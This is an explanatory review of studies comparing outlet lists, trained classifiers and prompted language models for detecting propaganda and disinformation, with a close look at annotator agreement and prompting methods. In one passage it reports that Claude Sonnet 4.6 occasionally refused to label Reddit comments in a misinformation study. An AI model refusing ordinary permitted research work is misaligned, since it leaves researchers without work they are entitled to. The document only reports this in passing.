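The reason is that two people who never open the articles will still agree some of the time. In MALINT, 63.5% of the articles are credible and 36.5% are disinformation. If both readers handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "credible" on 40% of articles (0.635 × 0.635) and both say "disinformation" on another 13% (0.365 × 0.365). That makes about 54% agreement by luck, once the two shares are added before rounding. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers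 covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the estimated agreement between the two readers is about 0.68 for MALINT, calculated as (0.853 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), and about 0.72 for MultiDis. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the two readers used each label as often as it appears in the final dataset.

A kappa of 0.68 and a raw agreement of 85% can describe the same performance, so a reader who compares one dataset's kappa with another's raw agreement will underrate the first. Kappa also depends on the mix of articles. If 90% of them were credible, annotators labelling at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time, and MALINT's 85.31% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.18.

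The lower figure for intent also needs careful interpretation, because it covers five yes-or-no questions per article, whereas credibility is a single choice. If the team counted only articles on which the annotators matched on all five, 92% agreement on each question would give an overall figure of about 65%, provided that the disagreements were unrelated. In that case, the annotators would have agreed on each intent question no less often than on credibility.

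Modzelewski and colleagues rightly point out that agreement before discussion shows how difficult the task was and doesn't measure the quality of the final labels, since discussion corrects careless mistakes. They also report agreement above 95% among supervisors at the end of the process, but this figure is much less informative because the readers had by then discussed their differences to reach a consensus.

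First-round agreement is still a useful yardstick for the models. If MALINT's two readers disagreed equally often in each direction, each would have confirmed about 80% of the other's disinformation labels, and scoring one reader against the other would give an F1 of about 0.80. In the 2026 paper, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 0.75 and 0.89 against MALINT's final labels, depending on the model and the prompt. The comparison is loose because the test articles are a subset with slightly less disinformation, but it suggests that these models already matched the final labels about as well as one trained reader matched another. A gap of one or two points between two detectors on this dataset is smaller than the disagreement between its labellers.

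### Articles that nobody could settle

When the MultiDis annotators couldn't reach a consensus, they labelled the article "hard to say", and the team left it out of the experiments. This happened to 18 articles, just under 1%. (Another 18 didn't fit their assigned topic.) Leaving out so few can barely change a detector's score. A detector that is right on 85% of the other articles and wrong on all 18 would still be right on 84% overall.

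The readers initially disagreed on about 13% of MultiDis, some 250 articles, and nearly all of these stayed in the dataset with a firm label after discussion. Scoring a model against the final labels gives these articles the same weight as those on which both readers agreed at once. The team published the labels from every round for both datasets, so researchers could report separate scores for the contested articles. These would be more informative than a single F1 score, because newsrooms need little help with obvious cases.

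MALINT's 1,600 articles are all labelled either credible or disinformation, because the team excluded unresolved ones before counting. Datasets drawn from EUvsDisinfo have no unresolved articles either, because the database contains only stories on which staff reached a verdict. A model therefore gets no credit on these datasets for answering "I can't tell".

Short claims often don't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether they are true. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts review 1,230 claims from 29 misinformation datasets, and every expert found that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without searching for evidence. One claim, for example, was that "the senator" said the earth is flat, without indicating which senator. Longer texts did better in the AI-assisted part of the study, probably because they give more context. The ISOT dataset passed this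 check despite its problems with words and dates.

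## Do language models detect propaganda better than trained classifiers and lists of suspect outlets?

Three common ways to detect propaganda automatically are to check who published a text, train a classifier on labelled examples, or ask a large language model. Researchers seldom test all three on the same documents. Tonneau and colleagues did so on their SWARM dataset, and the language models clearly performed best. In several other studies, however, small trained classifiers matched or beat much larger models that were given only a prompt. Most of the disagreement is due to differences in how many labelled examples the classifiers had and whether a short instruction can explain what the labels mean.

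### What SWARM contains

Tonneau and colleagues began with twenty narratives that recur in Russian state media. One is that the EU is a vassal of the United States, and another is that the Ukrainian army is weak because gay soldiers serve in it. For each narrative, the team wrote one search query in the propagandists' terms ("Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy") and one neutral query ("effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy"). Native speakers translated the queries to cover English, German, Polish, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi.

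On 29 and 30 January 2024, automated browsers in six countries entered all 360 queries into Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. The results led to 30,265 different pages. The team sampled 300 results per language and got 2,183 usable documents, since many of the others were behind paywalls, dead or unreadable. News outlets published 60% of the documents, and only 2% came from social media. The collection fairly represents what people find when they search for these twenty subjects, but not news in general.

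Members of the team and volunteers then read the documents in English translations by GPT-5-nano. They marked a document as supporting the narrative only if it clearly answered yes to the narrative's question, either by presenting the narrative as fact or by offering evidence for it. Quoting Russian officials with no context or counterargument counted as support. Debunking the narrative, giving both sides or dealing with something else did not. The coders were told to judge the content and ignore the source. Two coders read each document, and a third settled their disagreements. They gave 388 documents (18%) the "supports" label.

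The coders often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The third coder decided the 16% of documents on which the first two disagreed, and chose "supports" for 38% of them. About 18 of every 100 documents ended up with the "supports" label, and about six of those came from disagreements, so both coders had marked only about 12 as supporting. Scoring one coder against the other would therefore give an F1 of about 0.6 (12 divided by the sum of 12 and half of 16), which is a useful benchmark for the models.

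### Lists of suspect outlets

The simplest detector looks up a page's web address in a list of known propaganda sites. Tonneau and colleagues merged four public lists, one of them drawn from the dataset of Leite and colleagues. The merged list flagged 15% of the documents, and 43% of those supported a narrative. It flagged only 35% of all the documents that supported one. Its F1 was 0.39, not far above the 0.30 from flagging every page.

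The list raises false alarms because suspect sites also publish ordinary reports, as happens in datasets labelled by outlet. The misses matter more. The list overlooked 251 supporting documents, and the researchers place 69% of them on mainstream news, government, international-organisation or fact-checking sites. One of them is the *taz* commentary about sanctions as a boomerang. The 69% probably overstates how respectable the sources were, because "mainstream" seems to mean any news site that wasn't on the list, however small or partisan. Of the 173 documents that make up the 69%, only one was on a fact-checking site and about 158 were on news sites, which is also the total number of supporting news pages that the list missed. A longer list would catch some of these pages, but no list could catch the *taz* commentary without also flagging the rest of the newspaper.

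The list did even worse outside the news. It found 22% of the supporting blog posts and one of the 30 supporting pages from research institutes.

### Classifiers and language models on the same pages

Tonneau and colleagues trained three classifiers on the coders' labels. The first is XLM-R, the multilingual model that Leite and colleagues also used. The second fits a simple statistical formula (logistic regression) to the list of numbers that another multilingual model produces for each page. The third, SetFit, learns from pairs of pages with the same or different labels, which helps it learn from a small number of examples. The researchers trained each classifier on four fifths of the documents and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every document had been used for testing.

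The language models weren't trained on the labels. Two were open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano and its much larger GPT-5.4. All four received the same prompt, which included one worked example, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot. The team chose the prompt in advance and didn't tune it to improve the scores, so a tuned prompt might do better.

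| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for supporting pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of suspect outlets | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| XLM-R | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| SetFit | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

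The weakest language model scored 0.11 higher than the best classifier, a gap too large to be due to chance. The 0.01 difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4 is not meaningful by itself. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result in the study, 0.73, when it read the pages in their original languages, but switching to the original languages changed no method's score by more than 0.02.

GPT-5.4's score of 0.71 is higher than the 0.6 that two trained coders would score against each other. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the final labels contain fewer mistakes than a single coder's. Still, GPT-5.4 seems to be about as good at this task as one trained person working alone. The researchers call a score of 0.73 respectable but short of reliable, and advise anyone who uses such a model to measure propaganda to correct for its errors.

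The classifiers did so badly because they had few examples to learn from. Each round had about 310 supporting documents spread over twenty narratives, which is about 16 per narrative and fewer than two per narrative in each language. A language model has already been trained on text about subjects such as NATO and sanctions, so it can recognise them without examples.

Text length explains little of the gap between the classifiers and the Qwen models. The classifiers saw only the first 512 tokens of each page, but when the researchers cut the Qwen models' input to the same length, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 0.62 to 0.60 and Qwen2.5-72B from 0.66 to 0.64, both still far above the classifiers' 0.51. The shortage of training examples is the more likely cause, but nobody has tested this directly by labelling more pages and retraining the classifiers.

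### Mistaking the subject for the message

The smaller language models mostly err by mistaking pages that discuss a narrative for pages that support it. Based on the published precision and recall, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged about 280 documents and GPT-5-nano about 160. GPT-5.4, the largest model, wrongly flagged about 100 and missed about 120, so it does not lean towards false alarms.

Articles that support a claim can differ only slightly from those that oppose it. The coders' instructions include two articles that came up for the same search, both about Russia's claim to want a fairer world order. The one headed "Russia among leaders of process of building multipolar world" is an example of support, and the one headed "A 'multipolar' world defies the 'rules-based' order" is an example of the opposite. The invented Harnfeld rally raised the same problem, because a journalist repeated the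 candidate's words without endorsing them.

GPT-5-nano's false alarms were most common on three narratives: that Russia protects children from gay propaganda, that European elites are behind the gender debate, and that Western media censor important information. News outlets often report on these subjects without taking Moscow's side. The model had fewer misses than false alarms, and most of them concerned the economy, where a page can imply rather than state that Russia is thriving under sanctions.

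Human coders also tend to see endorsement where there is none. When two coders disagreed, the third chose "does not support" 62% of the time. That is a modest lean, but the first round of coding on the Polish pages also produced so many wrong "supports" labels that the team had the pages coded again. Coders disagreed most on questions of judgement. They split on 25% of the documents about whether the Russian economy is stable and 24% of those about Western censorship, but on only 5% of those about whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. The models also struggle with the censorship question, so some of their errors there may come as much from a vague question as from poor reading.

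Tonneau and colleagues suggest asking the model to quote the passage that endorses the narrative before it answers, but they haven't tested this. Training can also help. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, tested four language models, three of them with 14 billion parameters. The models had to sort English tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine into five kinds of propaganda or none. Before training, they tended to flag tweets that mentioned the war and used words such as "nazi", even when the writer was reporting or criticising. After training on just 210 labelled tweets, they made far fewer of these errors, and most of those that remained were borderline cases.

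The effect of training on the overall score varied a lot between models. It raised the weighted F1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 0.48 to 0.69 on the researchers' own categories, but that of Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 0.55 to 0.56. The study also shows that a large language model can be both trained on labelled examples and prompted.

### When training wins

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, found that training language models worked better than prompting them in 28 of 33 cases. It tested three open models on ten datasets in five languages, covering fake news, extremely partisan news, political leaning and harmful tweets. It tried several kinds of prompt, including detailed rules written with a political scientist.

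The advantage of training depended on the task. On partisan news articles, the best set of written rules reached a weighted F1 of 0.81, against 0.87 for the best trained classifier. On political leaning, where the training sets had 17,000 and 45,000 texts, the trained versions of Llama and Mistral averaged 0.77 or more, while Llama, the best of the models given only instructions, averaged about 0.42.

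These results may not generalise, for two reasons. The prompted models were all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, because the team had no hardware for larger ones. SWARM shows that prompted models improve with size, so a frontier model would probably have closed part of the gap. Some of the scores are also uninformative. Only 3% of the Bulgarian test tweets were harmful, so a program that labelled every tweet harmless would have a weighted F1 of about 0.96, and the best model scored 0.97.

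Modzelewski and colleagues report what looks like an even larger advantage for trained models. They trained seven small models on 770 MALINT articles and prompted five large ones from 2024 and 2025. Both groups had to identify which of the five malicious aims each article served. When a model had to name all the aims at once, the best small model, RoBERTa Base, reached a weighted F1 of 0.82, while the best prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.57.

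When the researchers instead asked about one aim at a time, the two approaches were nearly tied. Prompted models scored higher on three of the five aims, though by 0.01 or less on two of them. The trained models scored higher on attacks on international organisations (0.65 to 0.60) and on the promotion of social stereotypes (0.61 to 0.48).

RoBERTa Base's scores on the five separate aims average about 0.59, weighted by how common each aim is, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.82 on all five together. Training on all the aims at once may have helped enormously, or the calculation may also have counted something else, such as the many articles with no malicious aim. Llama 3.3 70B shows no such jump, with an average of 0.52 on the separate aims and 0.57 on all of them together. Until someone explains the difference, the separate scores are the safer guide.

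Trained classifiers and prompted language models also perform about equally well at detecting propaganda techniques in news articles. *Unmasking Propaganda* reports an F1 of 0.632 for a DeBERTa classifier trained on 371 articles and 0.636 for a prompted Gemini Flash 2.5. With 90 test articles, that difference is too small to show that either is better.

### Labels that follow house rules

Some labels follow conventions that a model can't guess from a short prompt. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, for example, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, such as the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. They marked each comment as spreading the claim, correcting it or doing neither. A small RoBERTa classifier, trained on 720 comments at a time, had a macro-F1 of 0.62. The best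 prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 0.50, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 0.42.

However, the prompt contained only the comment and three general labels, such as "spreads misinformation", and didn't mention the claim. The human coders had a description of each label for each claim. For the water story, "belief" included public outrage and hostility to billionaires. Someone who didn't know this rule probably wouldn't call an angry comment about billionaires misinformation, but a classifier can learn the rule from examples.

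When Lee and colleagues replaced the general labels with specific ones for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse", Sonnet 4.6's average rose to 0.57, which closed most of the gap with the trained model. The researchers chose these labels after reading the annotated comments, so Sonnet benefited indirectly from the labelled data. They attribute its poor first result to its safety training, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. The wording of the labels probably mattered more, since Sonnet refused only five times in 900 and an older version answered those five.

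A similar problem may have affected a test on Telegram posts. *Russo-Ukrainian war disinformation detection in suspicious Telegram channels* (Bazdyrev, 2025) used about 1,500 posts that annotators had rated on a three-step scale of suspicion. The annotators followed tips, such as giving the highest rating to a video of mobilisation in Ukraine and the lowest to an appeal for donations. GPT-4 had these tips in its prompt but reached a macro-F1 of only 0.38 on the final test, where always choosing the most common rating would score 0.29. XLM-R reached 0.42 after training on the labelled posts. It reached 0.47 when Bazdyrev first trained it to fill in missing words in 250,000 unlabelled posts from the same channels, evidently because this taught it how people write about the war.

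| Material and question | Training texts | Best trained model | Best prompted model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages: does the page support the narrative? | about 1,750 | 0.51 (XLM-R, SetFit) | 0.71 (GPT-5.4) | F1 |
| News articles: which of 14 techniques occur? | 371 | 0.63 (DeBERTa V3) | 0.64 (Gemini Flash 2.5) | F1 |
| News articles: does the article serve this malicious aim? | 770 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.74 | F1 for each aim |
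| Tweets: which kind of propaganda, if any? | 210 | 0.69 (Qwen3-14B) | 0.55 (Phi-4) | Weighted F1 |
| Reddit comments: belief, correction or neither? | 720 | 0.62 (RoBERTa) | 0.50 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Macro-F1 |
| Telegram posts: how suspicious? | under 1,500 | 0.47 (XLM-R) | 0.38 (GPT-4) | Macro-F1 |

Whether trained classifiers beat language models seems to depend on the number of examples of each category they have to recognise, not on the total number of training texts. Researchers built the Reddit set with equal numbers of each class and the tweet set with half propaganda, so a few hundred texts were enough to train on. In MALINT, the rarest aim appears in about 10% of the articles, or roughly 75 of 770, and the two approaches were close. SWARM had the most training texts but only 16 per narrative, and the trained models lost by the widest margin there.

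Labelled examples take a long time to collect because supporting pages are rare. At SWARM's rate of 18%, coders would have to read about 5,600 pages to find 1,000 supporting ones. If two coders each spent two minutes on every page, that would take around 375 hours of work. SWARM's searches were designed to turn up propaganda, so supporting pages are likely to be even rarer in ordinary news.

Nearly all the trained models in these studies were also tested on texts from the same collection as their training texts, an advantage they wouldn't have in practice.

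### When outside knowledge decides

Some texts make sense only to a reader who knows the background. Kramer, Golovchenko and Hjorth (2025), in *Detecting pro-kremlin disinformation using large language models*, tested large language models on tweets about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Experts had labelled a tweet as disinformation if it implied that Ukraine, the EU or NATO was responsible. One such tweet asks whether readers are really supposed to believe that rebels without outside support had anti-aircraft guns. It contains no false statement, and a reader has to know the case to see what it implies.

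The researchers gave the models a short version of the experts' instructions with a few labelled tweets and tested the models on 300 tweets. A student research assistant did the same task with the full instructions.

| Annotator | Precision on disinformation | Recall on disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Research assistant | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
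| Older trained classifier | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The large models beat the student, mainly by recognising tweets that required more knowledge of the case. Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of Llama 3 70B, did worse than the student on disinformation and hardly better than the older classifier. That classifier is a weak comparison because it dates from 2019 and its scores come from the full set of 10,018 tweets, which doesn't have the equal classes of the 300-tweet sample. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a trained BERT model, which might have been competitive.

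They also point out that investigators and journalists have covered MH17 thoroughly, so the models had plenty to learn from. They add that the models may do worse on recent events. Even on MH17, models still confuse what a tweet is about with what it argues. One tweet reported that someone at a Russian government address had edited Wikipedia to blame Ukraine for the crash. The experts labelled it as countering disinformation, but the model labelled it as disinformation.

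Maggini and colleagues tested small models on a Portuguese collection with equal numbers of true and fake stories. With step-by-step prompting, the best of them had an F1 of 0.32, worse than random guessing. The researchers conclude that small models don't know enough about the world to detect fake news from a prompt. But after training on 5,760 of these articles, the same kind of model scored 0.98. The training can hardly have taught it the facts behind the stories in the test set, so it must have relied largely on shortcuts such as style or subject. A prompted model's lack of knowledge shows in its low score, but a trained model can score very well without being able to tell whether a story is true.

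### The newest models

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of a model newer than GPT-5.4 on SWARM or any of the European disinformation datasets. *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (Kula and Tamajka, 2026) tests older models on 152 texts from MIPD, the expert-labelled Polish collection. Three open language models from 2024 and 2025 label each text separately, then debate their labels for up to 20 rounds. A fourth model chairs the debate and decides if they can't agree. The system had a macro-F1 of 0.87, and the researchers report that their approach does better than single models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

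Stronger models would probably raise the SWARM score, but it is hard to guess by how much. GPT-5.4 beat the much smaller GPT-5-nano by only 0.01 on the translated pages, and mistakes in the coders' labels limit how high any model can score.

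## Do emotion and authority mislead the models, and can prompting correct this?

A writer can make a false claim sound more trustworthy without changing the claim, for instance by attributing it to an expert. Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2024), in *EU DisinfoTest*, measured how much this affects large language models. They had GPT-4 rewrite short statements, some false and some credible, to appeal to logic, emotion or authority. On average, eight models caught 95% of the plain false statements but only 68% of those that appealed to authority. Members of the same team have since developed two prompting methods that make a model look for manipulation before it gives a verdict. Both raise F1 scores, but there seems to be no published test of either on the rewritten statements.

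### Making the test

The false statements are based on EU DisinfoLab's 2023 comparison of disinformation in 20 EU countries, which together have about 94% of the EU's population. An expert copied broad narratives from it, such as "The pandemic is a hoax", along with the articles it cites for them. GPT-4 then extracted more specific statements from those articles, for example that lockdowns are part of a plan to dismantle the economy. For each false statement, Microsoft's Copilot Pro, which also ran on a GPT-4 model, searched for credible sources and wrote a statement to counter it. GPT-4 then rewrote each of 150 false and 150 credible statements in three versions, one per appeal.

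Two experts had to approve every item at every step, and rejected about 56% of what the AI tools produced. One rejected statement, meant to answer a claim about France's economy, was about "Country E". Another was supposed to use logic to defend the EU's spending in Luxembourg, but used a figure for research budgets. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the broad narratives and about 0.8 for the later steps.

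That left 1,344 English statements, 784 plain and 560 rewritten. The experts kept 238 of the 300 emotional rewrites but only 153 of the 300 that appealed to authority.

### Authority hides false claims, and emotion discredits true ones

Each of the eight models, all released by mid-2024, judged every statement three times, and the majority answer counted. The main score is the average of four macro-F1 scores, one each for the plain, logical, emotional and authoritative versions of the statements. GPT-4o scored highest with 0.90, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.89. GPT-3.5 (0.76) and Llama 3 8B (0.74) scored lowest.

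Sosnowski and colleagues use "true negative rate" for the share of disinformation that a model catches and "true positive rate" for the share of credible statements that it accepts. This reverses the convention in most work on detection, where disinformation is the "positive" class and a "true negative" is a credible text that the detector correctly leaves alone. Their results show that authority makes the models miss false statements, but a reader who assumed the usual meanings would conclude that it makes them flag credible ones.

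| | Plain | Logic | Emotion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation caught, average of eight models | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Disinformation caught, GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Credible statements accepted, average of eight models | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Credible statements accepted, GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Authority affected some models much more than others. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, caught 98% of the plain false statements but only 27% of the authoritative ones. Without Mixtral, the average for authority would be 0.74 instead of 0.68. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet did best at 0.86, but their lead over GPT-4o amounts to only two or three of the 75 false statements in this group.

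Emotional language made the models slightly better at catching false statements but much more likely to flag credible ones. They flagged 31% of credible statements written in emotional language, compared with 9% of those written plainly. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted a dry statement that President Zelensky was working from within Ukraine, but flagged a version that praised his "unwavering commitment".

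The scores also varied by topic, with an average F1 of 0.86 for statements about migration but only 0.53 for those about distrust of the media. Many of the media statements are claims about motives that no record could prove or disprove, such as the claim that media companies spread fear on purpose. However, the topic scores seem unreliable, because Mixtral's best is 0.67 although its overall score is 0.78. If the researchers again averaged the four versions, some scores would also depend on very few statements, since there are only 100 about the media and 39 about history.

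Human readers were more suspicious than the models. In a pilot at the opening meeting of an EU-funded research project, 28 participants each judged 18 plain statements. The average participant caught 94% of the disinformation but accepted only 66% of the credible statements, while the models accepted 91% on the full set of plain statements. Three participants made no mistakes. None of the participants read rewritten statements, so the pilot can't show whether a named expert would have fooled them too.

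### How much of this comes from the test itself?

The length of the plain statements is an unintended clue. Credible ones average 30 words and false ones 14, because Copilot's replies include explanations and qualifications while the false claims are bare assertions. A program that labelled every short statement disinformation might score well, so the high scores on the plain versions probably overstate how well the models detect disinformation.

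Length doesn't explain the effect of authority, though, so something else GPT-4 added must have made the difference. GPT-4 also lengthened the false statements when it made them emotional, to an average of 34 words compared with 46 for the authoritative versions, and the models caught 97% of the emotional ones.

GPT-4 sometimes changed the claim. One plain statement is that sanctions against Russia will make European industries and economies collapse. In the authoritative version, experts at the International Monetary Fund warn of "a severe risk" to industry and a possible downturn. GPT-3.5 flagged the first and accepted the second, which counts as an error in the test. But the second statement is far milder, and a reasonable reader might accept it if the IMF really had given such a warning. In another item, a Harvard epidemiologist, "Dr. Jane Smith", says that severe Covid-19 is very rare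 in children, which is true, and that the urgency of vaccinating them might be reconsidered.

The experts' checklist allowed this to happen. For a false statement, they checked whether the rewrite matched the original and used the intended appeal well, but not whether it was still false. It is unknown how many of the 75 authoritative false statements GPT-4 softened this way, but the dataset is public and a fact-checker could probably go through them in a day or two.

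Other rewrites are false only because GPT-4 made up the evidence. One cites the Nobel Prize winner "Dr. John Smith" and a 2022 journal article on EU budgets. Another cites "recent health department reports" about Ukrainians in hospital beds without naming the department. A model without a search tool can't look these up. It may have learned enough about Nobel laureates to doubt Dr. Smith, but it has no good reason to doubt an unnamed health department. On items like these, the test mostly measures whether a model accepts a source it can't check. Accepting such sources is a weakness in a detector, since disinformation often uses forged and misquoted sources.

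The plain and rewritten versions aren't exactly comparable either. GPT-4 rewrote only some of the plain statements, and the experts then rejected different rewrites for each appeal. The 0.95 therefore comes from 452 plain false statements, and the 0.68 from 75 rewritten ones that cover partly different claims. A fairer comparison would use only the plain originals of those 75.

Finally, a language model wrote the statements, and each is only a sentence or two long, while a real propagandist has a whole article to build trust or anger. The test shows that wording can strongly affect a model's verdict, but the size of the effect on real news could be quite different.

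### Two ways to make a model look for manipulation

Sosnowski and colleagues suggest reducing a text to its bare claim before judging it, but they have not tested this. The later methods from members of the team leave the text unchanged and have the model analyse it before giving a verdict.

In 2025, Modzelewski and colleagues presented persuasion-augmented chain of thought (PCoT). They drew on a psychology experiment in which people who had learned about common fallacies became better at telling fake news from real news. PCoT works in two steps:

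1. The first prompt contains the article and the definitions of six persuasion strategies, with the specific techniques that belong to each. For every strategy, the model answers yes or no and gives a reason.
2. The second prompt contains the article again and the model's own report on persuasion, and asks whether the article is disinformation.

The analysis of malicious intent in the team's 2026 paper has the same two steps, and the team calls it intent-based inoculation. The name comes from a theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He argued that people resist persuasion better if they have first been given a warning and some arguments against it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Modzelewski and colleagues warn the model that the text may hide malicious intent, and they use the model's own answers about the five malicious aims in place of the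 arguments. The comparison with a vaccine is loose, because the warning and the analysis are only text in one prompt and the model doesn't carry any resistance over to the next article.

The invented article about heating bills in Harnfeld, which gives a false figure and attacks the officials behind a "suicidal" policy, shows what each method adds. The following reports, also invented, are examples of what a model might produce.

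| Method | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCoT | Attack on reputation? | Yes | Accuses the officials of hypocrisy |
| PCoT | Justification? | No | Cites no authority, popular opinion or shared value |
| PCoT | Simplification? | Yes | Blames one policy for all the town's troubles |
| PCoT | Distraction? | No | Stays on the subject |
| PCoT | Call? | No | Doesn't urge readers to do anything |
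| PCoT | Manipulative wording? | Yes | "Suicidal" |
| Inoculation | Undermining public institutions? | Yes | Shows the officials as reckless and selfish |
| Inoculation | Changing political views? | No | Supports no party or candidate |
| Inoculation | Undermining international organisations? | Yes | Presents Brussels as the cause of the hardship |
| Inoculation | Promoting social stereotypes? | No | Attacks no social group |
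| Inoculation | Promoting anti-scientific views? | No | Doesn't mention science |

With either report in the prompt, the model would probably call the article disinformation, and it would be right. But neither report addresses the word "tripled", the only false claim in the article. If the writer corrected the figure to 40%, both reports would stay the same, and the model would probably flag an angry but accurate article.

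Suppose the writer keeps the false figure but removes the angry language: "Heating bills in Harnfeld have tripled since the town lost its Russian gas, according to the Institute for Energy Prices." PCoT might report only one strategy, justification, and the intent analysis might find no malicious aim, so this version would probably go undetected.

### What the extra step gained

PCoT was tested with five models: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test sets were ISOT, MultiDis, EUDisinfo and two collections of Covid-19 misinformation, CoAID (news and social media posts) and ECTF (posts only). Each set had 400 to 500 texts, except EUDisinfo, which had slightly fewer. The average F1 for disinformation rose from 0.711 to 0.815. It rose more for articles (0.715 to 0.842) than for posts (0.700 to 0.758), probably because a longer text gives the model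 more to analyse.

The inoculation tests replaced MultiDis with MALINT and three of the five models with GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Average F1 rose by 0.062 on the English sets and by more in six other languages. Scores again rose more on articles (from 0.731 to 0.805) than on posts (from 0.686 to 0.720).

The measured gain depends on which ordinary prompt is used for comparison. The researchers used three: a short instruction, the same instruction with a request to think step by step, and a longer one that asks the model to reason from context. The longer prompt performed best. PCoT improved on it by about 0.07 and inoculation by about 0.04, compared with gains of 0.13 and 0.08 over the step-by-step prompt. In one case, inoculation lowered a strong score, with GPT-4o Mini falling from 0.887 on MALINT with the longer prompt alone to 0.877 with inoculation.

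The 0.104 gain from PCoT and the 0.062 gain from inoculation aren't directly comparable, because the models and one test set differ. However, both papers test Llama 3.3 70B on ISOT and the two Covid-19 sets. Llama's F1 on these three sets together was 0.839 using PCoT with the short prompt, while its F1 with inoculation didn't exceed 0.732 on any of them. For this model at least, asking about persuasion seems to work much better than asking about motives.

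Llama 3.1 8B with PCoT also scored 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 of two more expensive alternatives, OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. PCoT did about as well as chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its draft answer with its own follow-up questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, PCoT reached an F1 of 0.843 and chain-of-verification reached 0.835.

Nearly all of these models are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the most from PCoT, so a current frontier model might gain much less because it would start from a higher score.

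### How a wrong analysis can lead to a better verdict

It's odd that the models' analyses of intent should improve their final answers, because the analyses were often wrong. In the MALINT test that asked about one aim at a time, the prompted models' F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.74. The prompts in that test told the models to answer no when unsure, so the analyses used for inoculation may have had different errors.

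One likely reason is that the verdict doesn't depend on identifying the right aim, because all five aims are signs of disinformation. If the model labels the aim of an article about a stolen election as changing political views, while the annotators labelled it as undermining institutions, the analysis is wrong but still supports the right verdict.

The researchers' breakdown fits this explanation. For every model and aim, they calculated the F1 of the final verdict separately for articles where the model had judged that aim correctly and articles where it had misjudged it. Across the 25 comparisons, the verdicts were better after a correct judgement in 14, better after a wrong one in 10, and equal in one. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, had an F1 of 0.94 on articles where it was wrong about whether the aim was to undermine public institutions, and 0.84 where it was right.

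This doesn't mean mistakes are helpful. Credible articles have no malicious aim, so a model judges them correctly just by answering no. The misjudged articles therefore probably include a larger share of disinformation, and the F1 for disinformation rises with that share even if the detector is no better. The comparison would be more informative if both groups had the same share of disinformation.

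The PCoT experiments show more directly which parts of the analysis matter. The researchers removed parts of the method and measured the average F1 again. (The third figure is the average of the five models' published scores.)

| What the model did before or with the verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No analysis of persuasion | 0.711 |
| Analysed persuasion and gave the verdict in a single answer | 0.765 |
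| Analysed persuasion first, with only a general definition of it | 0.791 |
| Judged the six strategies first, without giving reasons | 0.799 |
| Judged the six strategies first and gave reasons (full PCoT) | 0.815 |

A general definition of persuasion produced about three quarters of the gain. The six strategies, with their many techniques and definitions, added only about 0.02. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model examine and write down how the text tries to influence readers before it answers.

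No experiment has tested the warning and analysis steps of inoculation separately, so the warning alone might account for much of the gain. Another team could easily check this, because Modzelewski and colleagues have published their code with the two steps as separate scripts.

### Better judgement, or just more flags?

A prompt that asks about malicious intent may simply make the model more suspicious, so that it catches more disinformation but also flags more honest articles. Precision and recall would show whether this happened, but the researchers published only F1 scores for both methods.

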